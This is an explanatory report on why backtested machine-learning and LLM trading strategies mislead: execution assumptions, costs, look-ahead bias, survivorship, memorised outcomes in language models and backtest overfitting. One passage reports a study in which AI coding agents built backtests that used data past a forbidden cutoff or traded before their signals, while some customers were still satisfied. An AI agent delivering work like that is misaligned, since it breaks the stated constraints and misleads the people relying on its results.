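# Why Backtested Machine-Learning Trading Strategies Fail in Live Markets, and How They Are Checked First

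## What a backtest simulates and what it leaves out

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have traded on past data. Banks, hedge funds, academics and private traders all run backtests because a computer can replay years of prices in minutes and nobody loses money if the idea is bad. Many of the strategies now tested use machine learning, where a model fitted to data decides what to buy and sell, instead of a rule that a person wrote. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that backtests are still the usual evidence that such a strategy has merit, and reports that the same strategies gave different results in a backtest, in paper trading (live market data, simulated money) and in live trading (real money, real orders).

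US futures regulation requires trading advisers who advertise simulated results to attach a warning. In one permitted version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 C.F.R. Subpart D—Advertising*, the adviser tells customers that the results "do not represent actual trading", that they may misjudge factors such as a lack of liquidity, and that the programs have "the benefit of hindsight". The size of these errors depends on the strategy and on which steps between data and trade the simulation performs.

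### From data to an order

The input to a backtest is usually a series of price bars. Each bar gives the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the volume traded for one interval, such as a day or an hour. Yu and colleagues computed 52 indicators from such bars for ten large cryptocurrencies and trained machine-learning models to forecast each coin's return over a fixed horizon. They then ranked the coins by forecast and bought the top few.

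Reinforcement learning skips the separate forecast and outputs a position directly. A program tries actions in a simulated market, receives a numerical reward after each one (often the change in the account's value), and gradually adjusts its policy, the function that maps the current situation to an action. Large language models (LLMs) take a written prompt with prices and news. Two of the LLMs in the cryptocurrency experiments returned the coin to trade, a decision to buy, sell or hold, an amount, and the prices at which to cut a loss or take a profit.

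Many systems express the position as portfolio weights, the fraction of the account's value to hold in each asset. A negative weight is a short position, in which the trader borrows an asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less. In the trading software *FinRL-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the strategy passes only these weights to the backtest or the broker. This keeps research code and trading code consistent, but the weights must still be turned into orders. An order has a side (buy or sell), a quantity, and often a price limit and an expiry time, and it may be rejected, partly filled or filled too late. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM trading systems, warns that a system that outputs only target weights, without modeling timing, fills and costs, hides the gap between the intended trade and the one a market would deliver. Of the 80 systems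 in the survey's core sample, 47 report explicit transaction costs.

### How an order becomes a trade

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a list of all outstanding offers to buy and sell an asset. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) uses the standard definitions. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the bid-ask spread is the difference between them. Depth is the quantity on offer at each price.

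A market order trades immediately against the best offers in the book, so a buyer generally pays the ask and a seller receives the bid. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and stays in the book if nobody matches it. Waiting may bring a better price, but the order then needs someone else's market order to arrive later, and *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) notes the risk that none will.

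Traders call the full or partial execution of an order a fill. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example in Microsoft shares, with a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069. A buyer orders 2,000 shares with a limit of $24.08. Sellers at or below that price are offering only 1,700, so the buyer gets those at the sellers' posted prices. The order for the other 300 becomes the new best bid, and the best ask rises to $24.09. A simulation that contains only the last traded price would have recorded a purchase of all 2,000 shares at one price and left the market unchanged. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similarly warns small investors in *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin updated in August 2026, that a market order can fill at a price some way from that of the most recent trade.

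Traders measure these differences in basis points, each one hundredth of one per cent; the Microsoft spread was about three basis points of the share price. Slippage is the difference between the price a strategy expected and the price it got. Market impact is the price move that one's own orders cause, like the rise in the Microsoft ask. Traders also pay fees. Yu and colleagues paid their exchange ten basis points on each ordinary purchase or sale of a coin, and five on perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and which they used for short positions. Because impact grows with order size, a strategy has a capacity, the amount of money it can trade before its costs use up its profit.

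### Measuring the result

A backtest produces a series of account values, which analysts condense into a few figures. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as short-term government debt pays) divided by volatility. For daily returns with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, and a daily risk-free rate $r_f$, the yearly figure is

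$$S = \sqrt{252}\;\frac{\bar r - r_f}{s},$$

where 252 is roughly the number of trading days in a year. A strategy that earns 12% a year with 16% volatility, when the risk-free rate is 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Some of that 12% may have come simply from a rising market. Beta is how strongly a strategy's returns move with the market, and alpha is the return left after accounting for that exposure:

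$$\alpha = R - \left[r_f + \beta\,(R_m - r_f)\right],$$

with $R$ the strategy's return and $R_m$ the market's. If the market returned 10% and beta was 1.2, alpha is 12 − (4 + 1.2 × 6), or 0.8 percentage points. An investor could have had the other 11.2% from an index fund and a little borrowing.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. An account that grows from 100 to 130 and then falls to 91 has a drawdown of 30%, even if it later recovers. Turnover is the value traded over a period as a multiple of the portfolio's value. With a turnover of 50 a year and a cost of ten basis points of the value traded, trading costs about 5% of the portfolio every year.

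Any one of these figures can be misleading on its own. In the 2025 cryptocurrency backtests, the language model DeepSeek had the highest alpha of any method, 278%, but lost 43% of its money. Its positions were leveraged (larger than the account could have paid for), and its volatility was 261%. Alpha is calculated from average returns, which can be positive even when large swings lose money. For example, a gain of 100% followed by a loss of 60% averages a 20% gain per period but turns $100 into $80.

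### One step of a simplified environment

In a backtest, a strategy trades in a simulated market, which researchers call its environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical environment for the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index. At each step the model receives 181 numbers: the cash balance and, for each stock, the closing price, the shares held and four indicators of recent price movement. The environment simplifies real trading by assuming that orders execute at the closing price, the market does not react to them, and each trade costs 0.1% of its value.

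With one stock, invented numbers and a model that outputs weights, a step goes like this:

1. Read the bar. The stock closes at 50 dollars. The account holds 800 shares, worth 40,000, and 60,000 in cash.
2. Choose the weights. The model outputs 60% stock and 40% cash. To get there the account must buy 20,000 dollars' worth, or 400 shares.
3. Fill the order. The program records a purchase of 400 shares at 50, at once and in full.
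4. Deduct the cost, 0.1% of 20,000, which is 20 dollars.
5. Update the account. It now holds 1,200 shares and 39,980 in cash. The next bar closes at 51, so the account is worth 101,180, a gain of 1,180 on the step.

The gain is also the reward from which a reinforcement-learning model learns. In the notation of Yang, Liu and colleagues,

$$r_t = (b_{t+1} + p_{t+1}^{\top} h_{t+1}) - (b_t + p_t^{\top} h_t) - c_t,$$

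where $b$ is cash before the fee, $p$ the vector of prices, $h$ the shares held and $c$ the fee. The program moves to the next bar and repeats.

The same choices appear in other papers. *FinRL Contests* (2025) charges a flat 0.1% per trade to cover both commission and slippage. *SAMP-HDRL* (2025), a system for managing share portfolios, uses the same 0.1% and explicitly assumes that the market can absorb every order promptly and that no order moves the price.

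### What the step leaves out

The timing in steps 1 to 3 is already doubtful. A model that needs the closing price can't decide until the market has closed, but traders must send an order that executes at the close before that price exists. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, notes that a signal that uses a closing price cannot normally be filled at that price. The mistake is easy to make even with care. In a small teaching environment in *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), the code comments specify that a decision at one close earns the next bar's return, which rules out profit from a move already past, but the code still books the purchase at the close on which the decision was made.

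The flat charge also ignores order size. An order for 400 shares may well fill close to 50 dollars, and ten basis points may even be too high a charge. For 400,000 shares, the same percentage is almost certainly too low. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, replaced the flat charge with one that depends on the order's size, the stock's volatility and the volume traded. Their best stock-trading program returned 34% out-of-sample (on data not used to build or choose the strategy) under the flat charge and 25% under the new one. Another program's return rose from 24% to 30%, and it traded less. So the flat charge does not always overstate a strategy's return, but it does distort what a program learns to do.

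Yang, Zhang and colleagues note in *FinRL-X* that backtests also have no order book, partial fills or delays, and often use data on only the companies that survived. Backtests also leave out server crashes, lost connections, the days a sale takes to settle, and margin rules, which set how much capital a trader must post. None of the five steps checks whether a trade is lawful.

Designers can add some of the missing market effects to a backtest. *RL-Exec* (2025) replays recorded bitcoin order books 20 price levels deep and fills each order level by level until the quantity on offer runs out. It also charges fees, adds a small delay and shifts the price against the trader, an effect that fades over time. This takes far more data than daily bars, and the simulation still represents other traders' reactions only with a formula.

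Testing strategies under the same simplified assumptions does not guarantee a fair comparison, because strategies trade at different rates and can lose different amounts to costs. *SAMP-HDRL* offers the common defence that, although its assumptions may overstate the performance of every strategy it compares, the comparison should stay fair because all of them face identical conditions. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran 12 strategies over identical artificial price paths, first with near-ideal fills and then with harsher ones. The ranking changed a good deal in a volatile two-asset market and little in a calm one, though the runs were short and the uncertainty was wide.

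### Four risks

Price risk is the risk of loss from moves in market prices. International banking standards use the term market risk, and *Market risk terminology*, from the Bank for International Settlements, defines it in essentially the same way. Suppose a stock drops 10% overnight and the strategy sells the next morning, in a busy market, 10% below the price in its simulation. The loss comes from price risk rather than a bad fill, because a holder who sent no order lost the same 10%.

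Liquidity risk is the risk that orders cannot be filled in the needed size, at the needed time, near the expected price. Suppose a fund sells a large holding in a thinly traded stock and the quoted price falls 10% as it sells. On a chart, this looks like any other price move, but the fund's own orders caused it, and someone with 100 shares could have sold near the old price. The BIS standards account for this difference with the liquidity horizon, which is the time needed to exit or hedge a position in a stressed market without materially affecting prices.

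Compliance risk is the risk that a strategy or its operator breaks rules already in force. The harms in the BIS definition are sanctions, financial loss and damage to reputation. A breach can occur even when each part of a system works as intended. For example, if an exchange caps the position that one firm may hold in a contract, two of the firm's strategies could each stay under the cap and pass their backtests but together exceed it. The firm would then have broken the rule even if every order filled well and no price moved against it.

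Regulatory risk is the risk that a change in rules, a new interpretation of them or an authority's decision will change what a strategy may do. Suppose a regulator bans short sales, which a strategy relies on. The earlier trades remain lawful, but the operator can no longer use the strategy, and its backtest loses its value because it relies on trades that are now banned. If the system keeps sending short orders after the ban takes effect, that is a compliance problem. If the ban drives prices up while the operator still holds short positions, the resulting loss comes from price risk with a regulatory cause.

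### Six premises

Anyone who concludes that a strategy will work live because it worked in a backtest relies on six premises, usually without stating them. The review by Xu and colleagues covers much of the first four. The threats to a backtest that it lists are the timing of information, the model's memory of past events, the choice of assets, costs, selection among configurations, and the market periods covered. The last two premises, on permission and on the running system, are not on its list.

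A strategy can still make money when one of these premises is false, through luck or because a real advantage survives the error, but the backtest no longer gives a good reason to expect it. The severity of the problem depends on which premise fails. If premise 1 or 2 is false, the backtested profit may reflect only hindsight or chance. If orders fill slightly worse than premise 4 requires, the analyst can subtract the shortfall and still learn something from the result.

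1. The test used only information available at the time. The opposite is look-ahead, the use in a simulated decision of information that was not available at that moment; a fill at the close that triggered the trade is a small instance. *Information from the future in the test data* examines the larger ones.
2. The result was not picked from noise. Anyone who tries a thousand strategies on one stretch of history will find some that did well by accident. Choosing a strategy because it fits the accidents of past data is backtest overfitting, the subject of *Choosing the best of many backtests*.
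3. The future market resembles the past one. A strategy fitted to years of rising prices has little to teach about a crash. The evidence is in *Price risk: market exposure, losses and changing conditions*.
4. Orders fill near the assumed price, at the size the operator means to trade. *Liquidity risk: the cost of turning decisions into trades* puts numbers on the shortfall.
5. Every trade is permitted, now and for as long as the strategy runs. *Compliance risk: trading rules the simulation does not contain* tests this against existing rules, and *What regulators require before an algorithm goes live* covers the authorities' side.
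6. The live system does what the tested one did. *What paper trading can and cannot show* and *From simulation to real money in stages* test this. Failures here fall mostly under a fifth heading, operational risk, which the BIS standards define as loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from external events. If a server crashes after sending an order and before recording the fill, the model's next decision starts from a portfolio the firm no longer holds.

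## Information from the future in the test data

Look-ahead is easy to miss because every figure has two dates, and a database may record only one of them. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) separates a figure's reference time, the moment it describes, from its availability, the moment a trader could first have read it. Suppose that on 10 May a company announces its profit for the quarter that ended on 31 March. The figure's reference time is 31 March, but a simulated decision on 15 April must not use it, because it only became available on 10 May. A decision at time $t$ may use a value with availability $\alpha$ only if $\alpha \le t$.

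Researchers usually guard against look-ahead by training a model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. Look-ahead can still occur, because a decision early in the test period can use data from later in that period.

### Prices from later in the day

In the five-step example above, the model needed the closing price, and the program filled the order at that same close. A related but much worse error is to read the whole daily bar and then record a purchase at the open. If a stock opens at 50 and closes at 53, the program buys at 50 with the closing price of 53 already among its inputs.

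Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors improve backtest results in *When Alpha Disappears*. They trained models on large US and Chinese stocks, tested them on each year from 2016 to 2024, and bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts. The clean version used data up to one day's close and bought at the next day's open. They then introduced one leak at a time and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the average rise in the Sharpe ratio from each leak across four kinds of machine-learning model, after costs of five basis points.

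| Leak | US stocks | Chinese stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Moving averages that include the next three days | 12.10 | 15.68 |
| Purchase at the open of a day whose full bar the model has read | 12.04 | 15.94 |
| Links between stocks estimated partly from later returns | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Inputs scaled with the average and spread of the whole sample | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Purchase at the same close the signal used | 0.07 | 0.06 |

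Without leaks, the Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.20 to 0.93, so the results of the two large leaks should make any investor suspicious. A small leak can do more harm because its result looks plausible. Buying at the same close used to compute the signal produced an average gain near zero, but the gain ranged from −0.31 to 0.48 in individual tests, and the 0.48 was added to a leak-free ratio of 0.93. These models forecast returns over 5 or 20 trading days, while a strategy that trades on overnight news might gain far more from a fill at the earlier close.

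Statistical corrections for luck don't reliably catch leaks of future information. *Choosing the best of many backtests* includes a strategy that was deliberately given future data, and it passes these corrections.

### Revised accounts

Companies and statistical offices sometimes correct figures they have already published. Suppose a company reports a quarterly profit of $100 million in May and restates it as $60 million in November. A database that overwrites the old number will then show only $60 million. In a backtest, a model trading in June uses the corrected figure, sells the shares, and avoids a fall in the price that nobody could have foreseen from the accounts published by then.

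Point-in-time data prevent this by keeping every version of a figure with the date it became available. A query as of 15 June returns 100, and a query as of 15 December returns 60. Researchers who lack such records often add a delay. For example, *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2022) matches a company's accounts for one year with its stock returns from July of the next year to the following June. This delay keeps a model from using accounts before they are published, but it can't recover a number that the database has overwritten.

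### Companies that disappeared

A list of stocks compiled today omits the companies that went bankrupt or left the exchange. If 90 of 100 companies gain 10% in a year and the other ten go to zero, an investor who held equal amounts of all 100 loses 1%, but a backtest on the 90 that still exist shows a gain of 10%. Analysts call this survivorship bias. It particularly inflates the results of strategies that buy after a steep fall, because the list excludes the stocks that kept falling to zero.

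Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, cite an estimate that survivorship bias adds 0.9 percentage points a year to measured mutual-fund returns, and argue that the effect is larger for individual stocks. Xu and colleagues more cautiously note that fund figures do not transfer directly to stock backtests. There is less disagreement about the remedy, which is to rebuild the list of eligible stocks as it stood on each date and record what an investor would have received when a company dropped out.

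The rule for selecting assets can also leak future information. FinCon, a trading system that uses several cooperating LLMs, drew its portfolio from stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that filter before the test period ended, and stocks often attract coverage because their prices have moved a lot. Xu and colleagues point out this filter but do not estimate how much it changed FinCon's returns.

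### Signals that researchers found later

An investor in 1990 could calculate how fast a company's assets were growing, but had no particular reason to. Economists identified asset growth as a predictor of stock returns only in the 2000s. A backtest that gives it to a model from 1990 onward may contain hindsight even if all the accounting data is dated correctly, because the researcher already knew that this input, out of thousands, had worked.

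Li, Yan, Rossi and Zheng tested how much this matters, using ordinary machine learning without a language model. They mechanically turned 240 items from company accounts into more than 18,000 candidate signals, such as ratios and yearly changes, whether or not anyone had later written about them. They mainly used boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The model learned from data starting in 1963 and forecast returns for 1987 to 2019. The strategy bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest.

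The published version of *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports a return of 0.95% a month and a Sharpe ratio of 1.02 when every stock had the same weight. An influential 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, which used signals known from the academic literature, had reported 2.14% and 1.73 with the same type of model. When larger companies received larger weights, the 2025 figures were 0.40% and 0.30, against 0.99% and 0.81 in the 2020 study. Neural networks showed a similar gap. Li, Rossi and colleagues then ran their own program on a collection of published signals, and its equal-weighted Sharpe ratio rose to 3.64. The signals therefore explain the gap better than any weakness in the programming.

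The 2022 working paper attributed most of the gap to hindsight. The 2025 version puts more weight on the choice of inputs, and the results of a simple trading rule support this. Each year, the rule ranked all 18,000 signals by how well they had worked so far, traded on the best tenth and bet against the worst. Using only information available at the time, it reached Sharpe ratios of 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with size weights. An investor could have narrowed the list without hindsight, so part of the advantage of published signals may come from sensible selection. Even these ratios may overstate what investors could have earned, since few in the 1980s had the computers or algorithms to apply the rule. Yan summed up the 2022 findings for Croft in *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?*, saying that machine learning made money but "it's not as impressive as shown by previous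 studies".

### Training labels that overlap the test

A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as a stock's return over the next 20 trading days. Suppose a researcher has data for days 1 to 1,000 and sets aside days 501 to 600 for testing. The label for day 490 covers days 491 to 510, so a model trained on it learns from prices inside the test period.

Purging removes every training sample whose label period overlaps that of a test sample. The test labels together cover days 502 to 620, so purging drops days 482 to 500 and days 601 to 619 from the training data. An embargo drops more training days after the test, here days 620 to 639, because a 20-day moving average on any of those days still includes a price from the period the test labels cover.

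Training data come from after the test period mainly in cross-validation, where a researcher tests on one block of the data, trains on the rest, and repeats with another block. A researcher who trains only on the past needs only the gap before the test. A random split is the worst choice, because it puts the days next to almost every test day into the training data. Xia and colleagues warn that a model that looks strong on random splits can perform much worse when the data are split in time order.

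Purging and embargo reduce the amount of training data. When labels cover a full year, purging removes about a year of data on each side of the test period. Neither method corrects data that include restated profits or leave out bankrupt companies.

### Checking a whole pipeline

Fonseca's check is meant to cover all routes through the data at once. It borrows the idea of non-interference from computer security, where it means that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs. In a backtest, the future takes the place of the secret. Let $I$ and $I'$ be two versions of a data set that agree on everything available by time $t$ and may differ in any way afterwards. The backtest is free of look-ahead if

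$$d_t(I) = d_t(I')$$

for every $t$ and every such pair, where $d_t$ is the decision at time $t$.

A researcher can test whether a decision uses later data by altering that data, running the backtest again and seeing whether the decision changes. This test can find a leak but can't rule one out, because the leak may affect a date that nobody tried. Fonseca's program instead analyzes the definition of the pipeline (the chain of steps from raw data to decision) without running it. For each result, it finds when the last of the data behind that result became available, and it rejects any decision at time $t$ that depends on data available only after $t$. The program still detects a later figure that has been given an earlier date, because it tracks where the value came from rather than its label.

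Fonseca tested the program on 53 deliberately difficult pipelines, 33 of which contained a leak. It caught all 33, while altering the data and rerunning the pipeline missed 18. The program also raised false alarms on 15 of the 20 clean pipelines, for example where a future value was subtracted from itself and so had no effect. Because the test used only hard cases, it doesn't show how common leaks are in practice.

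Fonseca proves that no program can certify every possible pipeline if the date on which one figure becomes available may depend on the value of another. This does not happen in ordinary backtests, where publication dates and market closes determine when data arrive. The larger obstacles in practice are that the checking program does not verify the availability dates it is given, and that most backtests are written in ordinary Python and must first be translated into Fonseca's small formal language.

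Automatic checks matter more now that AI agents write backtests. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four AI coding agents to find their own data and build a backtest for a simulated customer, using no data from after a cutoff date. In 55 of 120 sessions the agent kept its data within the cutoff, and in 63 its trades came after their signals. The remaining sessions are not all proven leaks, because sessions in which the agent delivered nothing to check also counted as failures. The customer was satisfied in 35 sessions, but 15 of those contained data from after the cutoff or trades that came before their signals.

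### Outcomes stored in a language model

If a strategy uses an LLM, information from the future can enter the test even when the pipeline is clean, and inspecting the pipeline cannot reveal it. Training an LLM means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to fit a vast body of text, and that text may describe the events on which a researcher later tests the model.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares tripled in July 2020 after news of a loan to make drug ingredients. The next trading day they rose by as much as another 318%, and the press covered the story for a long time. If a researcher shows Llama-3.3-70B the first day's headline and asks whether the shares rose the next day, a correct answer is no evidence that the model can forecast, because its training text almost certainly included that coverage.

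*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that language models can use information from after the period they are tested on. In one experiment, a model that read company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. In another, models recalled exact stock-index levels and economic statistics from before their training cutoff, the date their training text ends, but none from after it. A third study found that the Sharpe ratios of LLM trading systems fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. The effect depends on the task, however, and one study of next-day returns after news found only a modest bias.

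### Remedies for model memory

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff. Nguyen and Pham describe one such test, on Dow Jones stocks from March 2025, in which most LLM systems failed to beat buying and holding. This approach depends on knowing the cutoff, and vendors' dates are not exact. *HindsightBench* (2026) audits models using dated government economic statistics to find when their knowledge of outcomes ends. According to Ren and colleagues, it found that the 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their vendors stated. If a model's knowledge ends early, a test that starts after the stated date is still valid and only leaves out some usable months, but a researcher can't assume that every vendor errs the same way.

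The bigger drawback of testing only after the model's training cutoff is that little history remains. A few months may contain no crash and no change in interest rates. Xu and colleagues add that a strategy may do worse after the cutoff because the market changed, so the decline alone does not prove that the earlier results came from memory. Newer models also have later cutoffs, so a test period that came after one version's cutoff may overlap with the next version's training data.

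Hiding company names and dates lets a researcher keep the long history. But Ren and colleagues report that models could rebuild hidden names and dates from small clues, and that telling a model to ignore later events did not work. Hiding names also changes the task. When Glasserman and Lin removed company names from headlines before GPT-3.5 judged their tone, returns within the training period rose, because the model's general impression of a company had hurt returns more than its memory had helped them. Comparing results with and without names therefore mixes these two effects, and may even hide a leak.

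Some researchers train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. One such series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without this restriction. Ren and colleagues conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent forecasting skill was genuine. The true share may be higher, because training on less text probably weakens a model's forecasts for reasons unrelated to memory. The method requires reliable dates on the text, since an article edited after publication can contain information from after its listed date.

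Another approach keeps the model but changes how it produces its answers. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduces FinCAD, which uses a prompt designed to bring out memorised outcomes and then reduces their influence on the answer. FinCAD cut average returns within the training period by up to 67%, depending on the model. In 2025, after the models' cutoff, the three larger of the five models performed about as well with it as without it, which is the desired result. However, the test covered only five very large companies, and Xu and colleagues note that FinCAD's calibration used data from after the cutoff, which a trader would not have had.

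### What 18 studies of language-model trading report

Xu and colleagues examined how far published work deals with these problems. They chose 18 papers from 2022 to 2026 (13 trading systems, one benchmark, two market simulators and two proposed frameworks) and graded each on six threats, for a total of 108 assessments. "Adequate" means the paper documents everything the reviewers required on that threat, "partial" means it documents some of it or openly admits an omission, and "not reported" means the reviewers found nothing relevant.

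| Threat | Adequate | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 0 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Model memory | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Choice of assets | 0 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Trading costs | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Selection among configurations, and repeat runs | 0 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Market periods covered | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 6 | 58 | 24 | 20 |

The review is inconsistent about the row on market periods. Its table and its chart of individual papers show six adequate papers, but its abstract and text list four, with FinCon and another system, TiMi, as partial. With the text's count, the row would be 4, 8, 2 and 4.

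Model memory has the most gaps, with 11 of 16 relevant papers not addressing it. Others address it only partly. CryptoTrade, for example, gives the training cutoff for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which it also trades with. It justifies its choice of coins with market values from June 2024, although its main test period was in 2023. MarketSenseAI updates company accounts only as the reports come out, which is good practice, but it does not state when the company descriptions it uses to pick comparable firms became available. No paper rebuilt the historical list of eligible stocks or explained how its backtest handled companies that dropped out. FinMem chose its risk setting by the highest return in the test period, a problem the next section covers. The cost row is covered in *Liquidity risk: the cost of turning decisions into trades*.

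These grades describe what the papers report, not how biased their tests were. A paper graded "not reported" may have run a clean test without describing it, and a grade of "adequate" would not show that the code matched the description. Xu and colleagues chose the papers to cover the main types of system and did not rerun any of the tests, so the counts don't show how common the gaps are across the field or how much they inflated returns.

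Measuring the inflation requires rerunning the strategies under stricter conditions. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites FINSABER, a testing framework in which much of the alpha of LLM strategies vanished after controls for survivorship and look-ahead bias. In that framework, FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss. Nguyen and Pham point out that the new test also used somewhat different dates and included trading costs, so look-ahead bias may account for only part of the reversal.

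## Choosing the best of many backtests

A backtest free of look-ahead can still mislead, because researchers rarely run only one. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of a popular rule that holds a stock whenever its average price over the last $m$ days is above its average over the last $n$ days, with $n$ larger than $m$. Ten values of each give 100 versions of the rule, and a computer can backtest them all in seconds using only past prices. Even if the rule is worthless, some versions will have done well by luck. A researcher who keeps the best one has chosen it because it fits chance patterns in those prices, which is called backtest overfitting.

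An overfitted strategy usually loses its apparent advantage when tested on history that played no part in choosing it. A strategy with look-ahead keeps its advantage in that test because the same leak still supplies future prices, so it fails only in live trading.

### How much luck a Sharpe ratio contains

The Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate of the strategy's true Sharpe ratio, the figure it would reach over an endless record in unchanged conditions. Bailey and colleagues use a result by the economist Andrew Lo for the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between the two:

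$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + S^2/(2q)}{y}}$$

Here $S$ is the true yearly Sharpe ratio, $q$ the number of returns per year and $y$ the number of years. With daily returns, a Sharpe ratio of 1 adds only 0.002 to the numerator, so the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{y}$, which is 1 for one year of data, 0.5 for four years and 0.2 for 25 years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0 therefore has about one chance in six of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1 in a one-year backtest.

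Recording returns hourly instead of daily does not make the estimate more precise, because precision depends on the number of years covered. The formula also assumes that returns are independent and normally distributed. Real returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so the true uncertainty can be larger.

### The best of many useless strategies

Suppose a researcher tests $N$ strategies, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and keeps the best. Bailey and colleagues show that the winner's expected Sharpe ratio is about $K(N)/\sqrt{y}$, where

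$$K(N) = a + \gamma\,(b - a), \qquad a = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{N-1}{N}\right), \quad b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{eN-1}{eN}\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, $\gamma$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and $e$ is about 2.718. $K(N)$ approximates the expected maximum of $N$ random draws from a standard normal distribution, and dividing by $\sqrt{y}$ scales it to the standard error of the Sharpe ratio.

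| Useless strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

So luck alone would give the best of 100 worthless strategies a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on one year of data and 1.1 on five. Because $K(N)$ grows slowly, trying 1,000 strategies instead of 100 inflates the best Sharpe ratio about as much as cutting the history from five years to three.

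Solving for $y$ gives the minimum backtest length in years. With a shorter backtest, luck alone should produce the given Sharpe ratio. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, even if all of them are worthless.

A rule with a 20-day average makes nearly the same trades as one with a 21-day average, so 100 versions of one rule count for far fewer than 100 independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns of returns the trials contain. But automated searches can be very large. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes the parameter search on the trading platform Minerva, which by default runs 20 generations of 50 candidates, or up to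 1,000 backtests.

### Holding data back

The usual defence is to choose a strategy on one part of the data and test it on another. In a single hold-out, the researcher sets aside a final stretch, such as the last two years, and tests the chosen strategy on it once. This protection is lost if the researcher uses the hold-out result to choose a strategy or its settings, as FinMem's developers did with its risk setting.

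Bailey and colleagues add that a hold-out test does not account for the number of trials. If researchers run 20 worthless strategies through a hold-out test that passes 5% of worthless strategies, one will pass on average. Researchers who already know the market's history may also have designed the strategy around it. Leinweber and Sisk avoided this by presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

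In a walk-forward test, the researcher might train a model on 2015 to 2017, simulate trading in 2018, retrain with 2018 included and simulate 2019. Every decision uses only earlier data, as it would in real trading, and the simulated years form one long record. However, that record is still a single history, and the earliest models have little training data. A researcher who runs the whole procedure with 100 settings and keeps the best still has the same selection problem.

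Combinatorial purged cross-validation gets more tests out of the same data. It cuts the history into blocks and tests on every possible combination of a given number of blocks. With six blocks and two held out at a time, there are 15 splits, and each block serves as test data five times, which gives five complete test histories instead of one. Researchers apply purging and an embargo to each split. However, many of the models train on data from after their test period, so no trader could have obtained those results. Minerva's searches can use this method, but Santoni and colleagues note that the winner is still the best of many noisy estimates and that a longer search increases the bias.

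### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Since holding data back does not remove the effect of selection, statisticians also correct the result itself. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed comparing the winner with the best result that luck would produce, instead of with zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S - S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g\hat S + \frac{k-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right), \qquad S_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N).$$

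$\hat S$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day for daily returns), $T$ is the number of returns, $N$ is the number of trials and $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials. The skewness $g$ is negative when large losses outweigh large gains, and the kurtosis $k$ measures how common extreme returns are. Both are used to correct the standard error when returns are not normally distributed. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

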